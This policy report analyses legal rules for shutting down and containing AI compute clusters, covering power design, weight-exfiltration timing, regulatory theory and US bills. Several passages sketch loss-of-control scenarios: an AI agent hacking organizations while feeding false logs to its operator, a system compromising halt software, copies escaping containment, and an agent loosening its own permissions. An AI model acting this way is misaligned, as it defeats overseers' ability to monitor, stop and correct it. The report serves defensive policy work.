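# Prescriptive and outcome-based rules for shutting down and containing AI compute clusters

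## What a shutdown or containment rule for an AI cluster can require

An AI shutdown rule legally requires the operator of a large AI system to be able to stop it in an emergency. A containment rule requires the operator to keep the system inside a defined set of machines and networks. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed shutdown rules, mainly to address loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) follows the research organization RAND in defining loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

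A shutdown or containment rule can require specific equipment, such as a certain type of switch beside a certain door, or it can set a result, such as every chip stopped within ten minutes, and leave the method to the operator. Regulators of other hazardous industries have faced the same choice for decades. Data centers add a complication because their engineers have worked hard to keep them from stopping.

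The rule applies to a compute cluster, a large set of AI chips in one or more data centers, wired together to train or run models. The chips that do the intensive computation, usually GPUs, are called accelerators. A model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere.

A hypothetical cluster makes the rules easier to compare. It draws 100 megawatts, holds 60,000 accelerators, has five minutes of battery power and 48 hours of generator fuel, and runs a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. This size is realistic, though modest for 2026. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site that is part of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. The site has about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators, or 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, including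 networking and supporting equipment. The hypothetical cluster allows 1.67 kilowatts per accelerator; at Meta's ratio, its 100 megawatts would power about 55,000.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity arrives at high voltage, and transformers and converters bring it down in stages. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in AI training, describes a typical chain in which the utility delivers 13,800 volts and the processor runs on about 1 volt. Whether a stop works depends on the equipment between those two points.

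*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a vendor-neutral plan that supplies 100 megawatts of computing through 40 "power pods" of 2.5 megawatts each, spread over seven halls. Each pod has its own transformer, standby generator and automatic transfer switch, which moves the load from the grid to the generator. It also has four uninterruptible power supplies (UPS units, which hold the batteries) and twelve distribution units that feed the racks. In total, the facility has 40 generators, 160 UPS modules and 480 distribution units. Each pod has its own feeder, so an operator can isolate one without affecting the others. In the hypothetical cluster, each pod supplies 1,500 accelerators.

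When the grid supply fails, the UPS takes over within 20 milliseconds (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026). The generators then start and pick up the load. The National Laboratory of the Rockies reports that even without an outright failure, many data centers switch to backup power after three voltage dips within 60 seconds, and stay on it until someone resets the equipment by hand.

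Five minutes of battery power is a reasonable figure for some facilities and a high one for others. Schneider Electric's *Design considerations for the deployment of UPS systems in data centers* (2020) gives five minutes as typical for cloud and colocation sites (buildings where several customers rent space), and one to two minutes for the largest internet companies. Generators need 10 to 20 seconds to take over. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) notes that a cluster used only for training may have no UPS, because a training job that regularly saves its progress can restart from the last save. Mohammadi and colleagues, by contrast, describe large battery installations that could power a whole site for one to four hours. Batteries also don't always perform as rated. The journalist Naureen S. Malik reported in August 2026 that operators have had to replace some batteries installed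 to smooth AI power swings within months, or even weeks.

The fuel figure is better supported. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) reports up to 48 hours of fuel on site, with a separate tank for each generator. Under the Argonne plan, the hypothetical cluster would have 40 tanks, and no single valve would shut off all the fuel.

A rule that names equipment can also have different effects in different power designs. In a Google layout that Meier and colleagues reproduce, the generators connect to the medium-voltage network, upstream of the transformers that feed the racks. In the Argonne plan, each generator connects downstream of its pod's transformer. If a rule required a breaker at the transformer, opening it would cut off both the grid and the generators in Google's layout, leaving only the batteries, but in Argonne's it would cut off only the grid,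 and the generator would start.

A breaker on the output side of the UPS avoids this problem, but it may not cut all power to the servers. Many large sites duplicate their power paths. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes facilities with two complete sets of UPS and distribution equipment, so opening one path moves the load to the other. Some racks also have their own batteries, which *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of power delivery, places downstream of the room's UPS. Cutting the UPS output leaves these batteries connected, and the servers keep running until the batteries are drained.

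### From the chip to the outside network

Data moves through three sets of links. Very fast direct connections join the accelerators within a rack or a pair of racks. Meta's version joins 72 accelerators. A "back-end" network connects these groups so that thousands of accelerators can work on one training job. At Meta's site, it gives each accelerator 800 gigabits per second. A separate "front-end" network, at 200 gigabits per second for each accelerator, handles general traffic. Data going to or from the outside world would normally pass through the front end.

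Disconnecting the back end breaks up a large training job because the accelerators can no longer exchange results, but it does not stop a model small enough to run inside one group of 72 accelerators. Disconnecting the building from the outside leaves every accelerator running at full power but prevents the model from affecting anyone outside. Finding every link is hard. Colgan and colleagues note that if the operator will not cooperate, the authorities have to contact many private network companies, and one missed link is enough to defeat the effort.

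The 2-terabyte size of the weights is an assumption, since the leading developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models. It corresponds to a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. A single front-end connection at Meta's speed could carry the weights, which come to 16 trillion bits, in 80 seconds. Sending them out of the building within ten minutes would require an outside link of about 27 gigabits per second, less than a seventh of what Meta provides for one accelerator.

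### Stopping a model, stopping a facility, containing a system

Stopping a model means ending the processes that run it, which software can probably do in seconds. Meta's power-management program, Dimmer, reads the power draw of each switchboard every second, averages the readings over seven seconds, and slows the accelerators beneath any switchboard that nears its limit. Dimmer does not halt chips, but a halt command could reach them the same way. However, the command would depend on computers that the AI system may have compromised. Colgan and colleagues raise that possibility, along with the simpler one that copies of the model are already running on hardware the developer does not control.

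Stopping a facility means cutting its power regardless of what the software is doing, which is a crude measure. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), observe that unplugging a whole data center, including its backup supply, harms everyone else with important computing in the building. They also consider unplugging only particular chips or servers, which inspectors could confirm by camera.

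Containing a system means keeping the model and its weights where they are, whether or not the machines are running. Shutting down a data center does not contain a model if a copy has already left. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down a system confined to data centers is relatively straightforward, but they doubt that a shutdown is technically feasible once the system has spread to personal computers and other scattered hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy can run on many other machines. Most of the value of a shutdown therefore depends on containing the system beforehand.

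For the hypothetical cluster, the possible actions compare as follows. The times assume full load and no batteries inside the racks.

| Action | Time until the accelerators stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| End the model's processes by software | Seconds, if the control software still works | Other jobs on the cluster; copies elsewhere |
| Disconnect the grid | About 48 hours | The whole cluster, until the fuel runs out |
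| Disconnect the grid and block the generators | About five minutes | The whole cluster, until the batteries run down |
| Open every breaker between the UPS units and the racks | Almost at once | Cooling and lighting on separate circuits; copies elsewhere |
| Disconnect all outside network links | They do not stop | The whole cluster, without outside contact |

Different companies control these actions. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines in a colocation building. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version, the firm has no access to the building's breakers, and the building's owner may know little about what the machines are running. A rule that places the whole duty on "the operator" must specify which of the three is the operator.

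### One duty in four forms

Shutdown and containment rules come in four forms. The table defines each form and applies it to the same duty, stopping a cluster in an emergency.

| Form | What the rule does | The duty in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive requirement | Names the equipment, design or action an operator must adopt | The operator must install, at the entrance to each data hall, a hand-operated switch that opens the output breaker of every UPS module serving the hall. |
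| Outcome-based (or performance-based) requirement | Sets a measurable result and leaves the method open | Within ten minutes of an emergency order, the operator must stop every accelerator in the cluster, and must keep them stopped until the regulator lifts the order. |
| Capability requirement | Demands the ability to do something, with no figure for speed or reliability | The operator must maintain the ability to shut the cluster down in an emergency. |
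| Management-based requirement | Makes the operator analyze its own risks, write a plan and follow it | The operator must identify the ways in which a shutdown could fail, write a plan to deal with them, and follow the plan. |

An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive shutdown rule in an afternoon by finding the required switches and tracing the wires. But a data hall with batteries in its racks could pass that inspection and keep computing after someone pulled the switch.

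The outcome-based version covers accelerators that keep running on rack batteries, because it requires them to stop whatever their power source. But it takes more work to draft, because the drafters must say whether "stopped" means without power or merely idle, whether the time limit starts when the regulator sends the order or when the operator receives it, and how often a stop may fail before the operator is in breach.

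The capability version sounds similar but demands much less. Read literally, it would let an operator comply by disconnecting the cluster from the grid and waiting two days for the backup fuel to run out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would largely impose this type of duty. According to Anadolu Agency, developers would have to maintain abilities ranging from refusing new requests to shutting down completely.

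Under the management-based version, the plan might well contain a ten-minute target or a switch by the door, but the operator would choose these measures and the regulator would judge the operator's reasoning. This suits cases where the operator understands the cluster far better than the regulator does, though it also gives a careless operator a lot of discretion.

### The result a legislator wants and the result a rule can measure

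A shutdown rule is meant to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm, but a regulator cannot test for that in advance. Even an outcome-based rule therefore usually requires a substitute that can be measured, such as stopping the cluster within ten minutes.

An operator could meet the ten-minute target even if the weights left the building in that time, which the arithmetic above shows is possible. The ten minutes may also start far too late. In a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, an AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations over several weeks while feeding false logs to the firm that runs it. Stopping the cluster within ten minutes at the end of those weeks would still count as compliance. The shutdown can also do damage if a hospital's records are stored in the same hall.

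The time limit also strongly influences the design, even when the rule doesn't specify equipment. With a ten-minute limit, the operator of the hypothetical cluster could disconnect the grid, block the generators and let the batteries run down, which takes about five minutes at full load. At half load the batteries last ten minutes or longer, so this cheap method might fail a test on a quiet day even though it would pass on a busy one. A two-minute limit would rule it out, and the operator would need software or breakers that act downstream of the batteries.

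### Four tests for comparing rules

The first test of a rule is whether someone outside the company can verify, before any emergency, that the operator complies. An outsider can easily confirm that a required shutdown switch exists. Checking that a cluster can stop within ten minutes takes a trial, and a full trial means halting 60,000 accelerators and losing the revenue they would have earned.

Flexibility is how much room a rule leaves for different designs. Without it, a rule may not work at some sites. For example, the same breaker isolates the generators in Google's layout but starts them in Argonne's, and a training site with no UPS would have no UPS breakers for the prescribed switch to open.

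Enforcement covers what a regulator can do about a breach. It requires a breach the regulator can prove, a company that clearly owes the duty, and a penalty or order that changes the company's behavior, preferably before a shutdown is needed.

The last test is obsolescence, the risk that a rule still binds operators after the hardware it assumed is gone. Racks of ordinary servers drew around 30 kilowatts at their peak. AI racks now draw more than 100, and *EasyRider* describes standards designed for 1 megawatt. The switch in the sample prescriptive rule is already inadequate where batteries have been moved into the racks. An outcome-based rule becomes outdated more slowly, but its numbers can still become outdated. A ten-minute limit offers some protection against the theft of a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link, which would take about 27 minutes, but none over a 100-gigabit link, which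 would take under three.

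## What regulatory theory predicts

Economists and legal scholars have worked out when each form of rule should succeed. They reason mostly from costs and from who has which information, because few researchers have measured results. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) finds that outcome-based rules are almost universally praised but that the case for them is still largely conjecture. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, conclude in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that the evidence for the other forms is no stronger, and that people who claim advantages for one form or another too often rely on anecdote. Theory can still show which facts about compute clusters matter when choosing a form of rule.

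### When a detailed rule pays for itself

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is set before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court or regulator decides afterwards what speed was unreasonable.

Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is separate from the one between prescriptive and outcome-based requirements. A required switch and a ten-minute limit are both rules, because an operator can read either one and know what to do. The capability requirement is a standard, because nobody knows what speed is sufficient until an official decides.

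A rule costs more to write than a standard, since the regulator has to do the research first. Under a standard, each operator pays lawyers and engineers to guess what it requires, and officials then work out the answer case by case, which makes a standard more expensive to use. So a rule makes more sense the more often people will apply it.

Suppose a detailed shutdown rule costs R to write, and saves s at each site that would otherwise have to interpret a vague duty. With N sites the total saving is N × s, so the rule pays only if N is greater than R/s. If R is $20 million and s is $0.5 million, the break-even point is 40 sites. At 30 sites the rule loses $5 million, and at 100 it gains $30 million. The figures are invented, and the break-even point moves a long way when they change:

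| Assumption | Calculation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| One rule suits every site | $20 million ÷ $0.5 million | 40 sites |
| New hardware makes the rule useless halfway through its expected life, halving the saving | $20 million ÷ $0.25 million | 80 sites |
| The rule is wrong for one site in ten, and each mistake costs $3 million | $20 million ÷ ($0.5 million − $0.3 million) | 100 sites |
| Sites use five power designs, and each design needs its own $20 million rule | $100 million ÷ $0.5 million | 200 sites |

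There are fewer AI clusters than there are facilities in most regulated industries. The US offshore oil regulator oversees more than 2,000 facilities, so a detailed rule that saved $0.5 million per facility would save $1 billion there. A shutdown rule for AI clusters of 100 megawatts or more would probably cover between a few dozen and a few hundred American sites. That number is close to the break-even point for a detailed rule if the sites are alike, and quite possibly below it if they differ.

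The size of each cluster adds little to the case for prescriptive rules. The hypothetical cluster has 40 identical power pods under the Argonne plan, but an engineer who works out how to stop one pod knows how to stop them all, so a prescriptive rule saves that work only once per site. Large operators can also afford to work out what a vague duty requires, since spending half a million dollars on it would be trivial next to the price of 60,000 accelerators.

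Variety in power designs matters more. A rule requiring a switch on the UPS output covers too much at a site with no UPS and too little at one with batteries in its racks. Kaplow treats this poor fit as a problem of the rule's simplicity, separate from the choice between rules and standards. A longer rule with a clause for each power design would fit better but raise R.

These calculations cover the cost of writing and applying the law but leave out the harm it is meant to prevent, which could easily be larger. Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. If a clear rule lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, it would repay its $20 million cost at a single site. A standard is particularly weak here because the first authoritative ruling on what "able to shut down" means might come after a shutdown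 has failed.

### Matching the form of a rule to the industry

A regulator that wants to write a specific rule has to decide which part of a firm's work the rule will govern. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that work into planning, acting and output. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, govern how the firm acts. Outcome-based rules govern its output, and management-based rules govern its planning.

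In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, the choice of rule depends on how alike the firms are, both at a given moment and over time, and on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about or a close proxy. Prescriptive rules suit firms that are alike and use stable technology. Outcome-based rules suit results that are cheap to measure, and they generally cost less for the same benefit because each firm can look for its own cheapest method. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

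AI clusters differ, as the Google and Argonne layouts show, and their hardware changes within a few years. Both are reasons against prescriptive rules for most of the power system.

A regulator can measure the result of a shutdown if the operator agrees to a trial, because an inspector can watch the power meters and time the fall to zero. Containment is harder to measure because it requires that no copy of the weights has left, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. The framework therefore points toward outcome-based rules for stopping a cluster and management-based rules for containing a model. Its implications are less clear for a shutdown that an AI system is trying to obstruct, since a trial on an ordinary day would not show whether the shutdown would still work.

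Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has applied a management-based rule to meat and poultry plants, which must list the hazards at every stage of processing and find the points where they can control those hazards. The plant sets a limit at each point, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. A similar rule for AI clusters would leave the choice of limits to the operator. The operator might name the link between the cluster and the outside network as a control point, set a limit on how much data may leave in an hour, and say who disconnects the link when traffic exceeds that limit.

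The weakness is that the operator may plan and then do nothing. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for reducing that use but, as Coglianese and Lazer note, does not require them to carry the plans out. A containment rule on that model would guarantee only written plans. Coglianese and Lazer warn more generally that if the regulator cannot make firms take the public's interest seriously when planning, firms will probably not implement the costly parts.

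The National Academies add liability to the list and sort rules in two ways. A rule can require a means or an end, and it can target one contributor to the risk ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro").

| Type of rule | When it should work | Example for a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow means (prescriptive) | The cause is well understood, a trusted remedy exists, and it suits most firms | A switch at the entrance to each data hall |
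| Narrow ends (outcome-based) | The regulator can measure a result closely connected to the final harm | Every accelerator stopped within ten minutes |
| Broad means (management-based) | Risks differ from site to site and arise from interactions the regulator cannot see | A plan for the ways a shutdown could fail |
| Broad ends (general duty or liability) | The harm is plain to see, and the firm can pay for it | Payment for any harm the AI system does |

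The capability requirement does not fit neatly into any row because it sets an end without a measure. New Zealand tried something similar with flexible performance standards for buildings, and the National Academies report that enforcement failed because the standards were too vague for regulators to tell whether a building met them.

Regulators rarely choose one type of rule for a whole industry and instead choose a type for each part of the problem. US pipeline rules require a specific electrical treatment against corrosion, because engineers understand external corrosion well and the treatment works almost everywhere. For pressure, the rules give a formula for the safe maximum and let the designer choose the steel and the wall thickness. The risk of someone digging into a pipe depends on who lives and works nearby, so operators must join a call-before-you-dig service and write a damage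 prevention program for their own routes.

A shutdown law could divide the same way. It could standardize the position and labeling of manual controls, since emergency crews benefit from finding them in the same place everywhere, and set a numerical limit on stopping time. It should probably require a plan for compromised control software and for AI agents that feed false logs to their operators.

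### What the regulator has to be able to do

A regulator also needs staff who can enforce the rule. The US offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors, who make more than 20,000 inspections a year, or about 160 each. They manage this by working through checklists, sometimes at several facilities in a day. Checklists suit prescriptive rules, and the agency had to rethink its staffing when it also began to require management systems.

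Britain and Norway together oversee fewer than 500 offshore facilities, with relatively large and expert staffs. British inspectors spend days on a platform, watching the work and talking to managers and crew. Canada's energy regulator has found that auditing one operator's management system can take nearly a year. At that pace, ten audit teams would need four years to audit 40 AI clusters, and some of the equipment in the first cluster would have changed before they returned.

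The small number of clusters is a reason not to write a detailed rule, but it also makes close supervision more affordable. Hiring is probably the harder problem. The US pipeline agency struggles to recruit and keep qualified staff, partly because private firms pay more, and AI companies can presumably outbid a government by a wider margin than pipeline companies can. US agencies would also face a legal obstacle. British and Norwegian officials consider close collaboration with industry and workers essential to their approach, but the National Academies point out that US agencies work under norms that limit how far they can deal privately with some interested parties while leaving out others.

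Large pipeline companies tended to like management-based rules, but hundreds of small gas utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to write the programs these rules require and wanted clear instructions instead. A leading AI developer resembles the large pipeline companies. A small firm that adapts a licensed model and rents machines in someone else's building is closer to the gas utilities and might do better with a checklist.

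### Meeting the target and missing the purpose

US policy leans toward outcome-based rules. A Clinton-era executive order, still in force when the National Academies reported in 2018, tells federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible. Coglianese has repeatedly warned against taking the advantages of such rules for granted. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), he describes four problems: litigation, cheating, compliance that follows the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and targets that address only one goal.

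In the best-known case of cheating, Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that recognized the official test and reduced emissions only while the test ran. An AI operator could cheat more easily if it knew the date of a shutdown trial. It could run the batteries down beforehand, or temporarily move jobs that are hard to stop to another site.

An operator could also stay within the law and pass a trial that proves little. Early US air bag rules required tests with crash dummies the size of an average man, and bags that passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk. A shutdown trial at full load has a similar flaw. An operator who lets the batteries run down could pass it but miss the limit on a quiet night, when a lighter load drains them more slowly.

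The fourth problem, and the hardest to see in advance, is that a rule can omit an outcome that matters. Regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers complied with containers that adults could hardly open either. Frustrated adults left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to require that adults be able to open the containers. Similarly, under a shutdown rule that measures only speed, an operator would get no credit for preventing accidental stops or for saving other customers' data before the power goes off.

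A strict enough target also removes the choice of methods that justified an outcome-based rule. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one diesel exhaust limit by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because no other available technology would meet it. A two-second stopping time could leave operators of AI clusters with just as little choice. Even so, they could adopt a better method invented later without waiting for a waiver or an amendment, as they would have to under a rule that named the equipment.

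The Regulatory Review essay acknowledges that these problems can arise under any form of rule, and companies can evade management-based rules by staying below the threshold at which they apply. Some small chemical firms moved hazardous stock off-site to avoid having to write a risk plan, and kept part of it in unsafe conditions. Similarly, a company could avoid a 100-megawatt threshold by splitting its accelerators among three 40-megawatt buildings. To prevent this, drafters would have to specify that linked buildings count as one cluster, because the word "site" does not establish that.

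### Rare disasters and the limits of fines

The simplest outcome-based rule, the broad-ends row of the table, would make the operator pay for whatever harm its AI system does. In principle, this rule is hard to improve on. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard model. A firm spends x on care, an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), and the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. If the firm must pay for all the harm, that total is also its expected cost, so it chooses the right amount of care without instructions, and the court needs to know only how much harm occurred.

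The model assumes the firm can pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the inability to pay in full as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. The others are whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk, whether the firm might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Suppose a better shutdown system costs $50 million and, over the life of a cluster, cuts the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Expected harm falls by $100 million, so the system is worth buying. A firm that would have to pay the full $200 billion would buy it. But a firm with $10 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the system reduces its expected loss by just $5 million, and it does better to keep the $50 million and take the risk. The system would pay for itself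 only if the firm had at least $100 billion to lose.

A few of the largest technology companies may have that much, but the small firm renting machines does not. The National Academies give further reasons why liability works badly for catastrophes. Insurance can reduce a company's loss, the law sometimes caps its liability, as with nuclear accidents and oil spills, and managers may expect to leave before a catastrophe happens. With AI, victims may also be unable to show whose failure caused the harm if a model has spread to many machines and several companies have modified it.

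Three of the four considerations suggest that liability alone is poorly suited to a loss-of-control disaster, because the firm may be unable to pay, it may escape suit, and the sums involved far exceed the cost of inspections. The fourth, the operator's better knowledge, favors liability because it is a reason to leave the operator some choice of method, but outcome-based or management-based regulation can do that too.

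A firm's limited ability to pay matters much less when rules target narrow outcomes. A fine for failing a shutdown trial only has to make compliance cheaper than noncompliance, even if the fine is smaller than the harm of a disaster. A firm with $10 billion could pay a $100 million fine, and the prospect of that fine would persuade it to buy the $50 million system if trials exposed a bad system more than half the time. This is a strong reason to measure stopping times in advance and keep liability as a backstop.

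The regulator would then be relying on the trial as a proxy for the disaster, with little chance to find out how good a proxy it is. If disasters came once a century on average, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90 percent, and if they came twice as often, it would still be about 82 percent. The National Academies suggest collecting data on near misses, which for a cluster might include halt commands that failed or agents that reached machines outside their limits. But they caution that near misses may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to support an enforceable target. Data on near misses can still help a regulator notice that a rule is failing.

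### Principles first, and equipment that is hard to change

Regulatory theory for AI has mostly dealt with what developers do in software and in their own organizations. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulation of frontier AI, their term for the most capable general-purpose systems, begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. They also recommend that regulators closely supervise how developers comply and urgently build up their own expertise. They add that the law should probably move toward specific rules as everyone learns what works.

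Their argument partly follows Kaplow's. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to apply. Early on, nobody knows enough to write good rules, so principles work better. Without close supervision, though, principles would give a careless developer too much freedom, so supervision is essential to the proposal. On the scale from specific rules to principles, a ten-minute limit and the required switch are both at the specific end.

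Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Several look weaker for electrical equipment than for AI models. One is that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. That is true of loss of control, but engineers have long been switching off large electrical loads. Another is that AI developers are best placed to invent safety measures, but the person who knows the breakers may work for a landlord or an equipment maker. The assumption that developers' interests differ from the public's holds at least as well for electrical equipment as for AI models, because every minute a cluster is stopped costs its operator money.

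The larger difficulty is the cost of changing a cluster after it is built. A developer can rewrite a testing policy in a week, but an operator who has built a data hall around one arrangement of batteries and breakers may have to take equipment out of service and rebuild it. A country that starts with a principle could therefore end up with many finished clusters that are expensive to bring up to the eventual rule, though a detailed rule adopted at the start could require the wrong breakers in every cluster.

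Suppose a hardware shutdown system costs $10 million to include during construction and $40 million to add later (both figures are invented). Suppose also that the regulator will eventually require some such system, and let p be the chance that it will require today's preferred design.

If the regulator waits, the cluster's operator pays $40 million for a retrofit later. If the regulator mandates today's design, the operator pays $10 million now, plus $40 million for a replacement if that design turns out to be wrong. If p is the probability that the design is right, the expected total is $10 million + (1 − p) × $40 million, so the early mandate is cheaper whenever p is above one quarter. When retrofits are expensive, then, a regulator can justify prescribing equipment with fairly low confidence in the design, and the case for starting with principles alone looks weak.

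The regulator could hedge more cheaply, however, by requiring operators to prepare for the equipment with space beside the switchboards, breakers that accept a remote signal, and circuits that allow one section to be shut down at a time. If that cost $2 million and reduced the cost of the later retrofit to $15 million, the total would be $17 million. Mandating the full system immediately would then have the lower expected cost only if p were above about 83 percent. Argonne's separate feeders already provide part of this preparation.

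If a cluster only leaves room for shutdown equipment, it has to rely on software or improvised switching in an emergency until the equipment is installed. These sums don't include that risk. If legislators think an emergency is likely within a few years, installing an imperfect breaker now may be better than waiting for a good one. They could also require operators to pass an interim stopping test using any method they have.

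This mixture fits what Schuett and colleagues propose better than it may seem, since they accept that some requirements can be rules from the start and that the right level of detail differs between requirements. Their sequence seems sound for halting software and containing models, where operators can revise their methods cheaply. For power equipment in clusters not yet built, regulators should first specify, in some detail, the features that would be expensive to add later. In clusters already operating, those features can no longer be added cheaply, so a regulator unsure of the design has more reason to wait before ordering changes to the wiring.

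## How bills in the United States and Britain word the duty

American and British bills have mostly required the ability to shut down, without giving a figure for speed or reliability. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, set the pattern. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," which meant they would stop training and running the model and every modified version under their control. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines their customers used. "Promptly" is a standard in Kaplow's sense because it left a court to decide how fast the shutdown had to be. Because the duty covered only copies the developer controlled, a full shutdown could have left stolen copies running.

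Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no shutdown duty and is mostly management-based. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that commits to a shutdown procedure in its framework must follow it, but the law doesn't require the framework to include one.

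Montana's Right to Compute Act changed in a similar way before it became law in 2025. As introduced, it required a company that used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version requires a risk management policy instead. The company has to consider recognized guidance when it writes the policy. Some of that guidance covers deactivating AI systems, but a company can consider it without being able to deactivate its own system.

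### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would bring the capability requirement back at the national level. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in July 2026. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, to write rules for companies with large AI systems. The main clauses take different forms:

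| Clause | Form | Figure for time or reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a technical capability to stop inference (running the trained model), end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down | Capability | None |
| Report an incident to the Secretary | Prescriptive | Within 15 days of learning of it |
| Be able to respond in steps: slow the system, disable a function, suspend it, or move users to a backup or an earlier version | Capability, if the Secretary chooses to require it | None |
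| Follow published standards for shutting a system down | Voluntary | None |
| After an emergency order, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users, and confirm compliance | Prescriptive | "As soon as practicable" |

No clause is outcome-based, and none mentions electricity or data centers. For the hypothetical cluster, a software command that ends the model's processes would provide all four required abilities under normal conditions. The bill does not address whether the command would still work after an AI system had compromised the computers that send it. The Secretary could probably add a time limit or a reliability figure when writing the rules, but would not have to.

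The stepped responses are a good idea, and other shutdown proposals mostly lack them. An operator whose only choice is to stop everything will hesitate, especially if a hospital depends on the system. An operator who can halve the model's speed or return to an earlier version can act on weaker evidence. The bill accordingly links these steps to a "credible risk" of an incident and requires the Secretary to consider whether the steps might disrupt critical infrastructure.

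The timetable is odd because the binding rules are due 90 days after enactment and the voluntary standards after 180. Companies could therefore be under the duty for three months before the government told them what a good shutdown looks like. New rules are due every year, and the Secretary could write the standards into the second set, about nine months after publishing them. Annual revision protects against obsolescence better than anything else in the bill. But it also means repeating the rulemaking every year, and an operator choosing breakers that should last for decades would have to guess what the next few sets of rules will require.

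### Which companies and which models

The duty falls on a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers that system to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud computing prices.

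At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, $100 million buys about 33 million accelerator-hours, which the hypothetical cluster would use up in 23 days. If the price fell to $1.50, the cluster could train for 46 days before its model reached the threshold. SB 1047 also used a $100 million figure but calculated the cost using the price at the start of training. Under the US House of Representatives bill, which refers only to the prevailing price, a model might drop below the threshold a few years after training without changing. The Secretary could correct this, since the bill calls for new definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

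The second condition excludes a company that develops a powerful model but offers it to nobody. It is less clear whether the condition also excludes the unreleased models of a company that sells other models. A developer with a large public product is a covered company, and it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity." An unreleased model that cost enough to train arguably fits those words, but the company could argue that the whole definition covers only technology it offers to others. The question matters because a developer may run its most capable model only internally, with access to the developer's code and clusters.

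The bill probably would not cover any of the three companies in Colgan and colleagues' example of an adapted model running on rented machines, either. The firm that adapts the model would probably earn far less than $500 million from it, the building's owner operates no AI system, and the original developer does not run the adapted version.

### Emergency orders and audits

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary has to determine that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include conduct that may hurt nobody, such as interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or concealing actions from a monitor.

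Any "loss-of-control scenario" also counts as an incident, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This is much broader than RAND's definition, which requires human oversight to fail. Read literally, the bill's definition covers a coding agent that loosens its own permissions to finish a routine job. This breadth would let the government act before anyone was hurt, but it could also produce more reports than an agency can read. The bill lets the Secretary revise the definitions of covered companies and systems, but gives no similar power over the definition of an incident.

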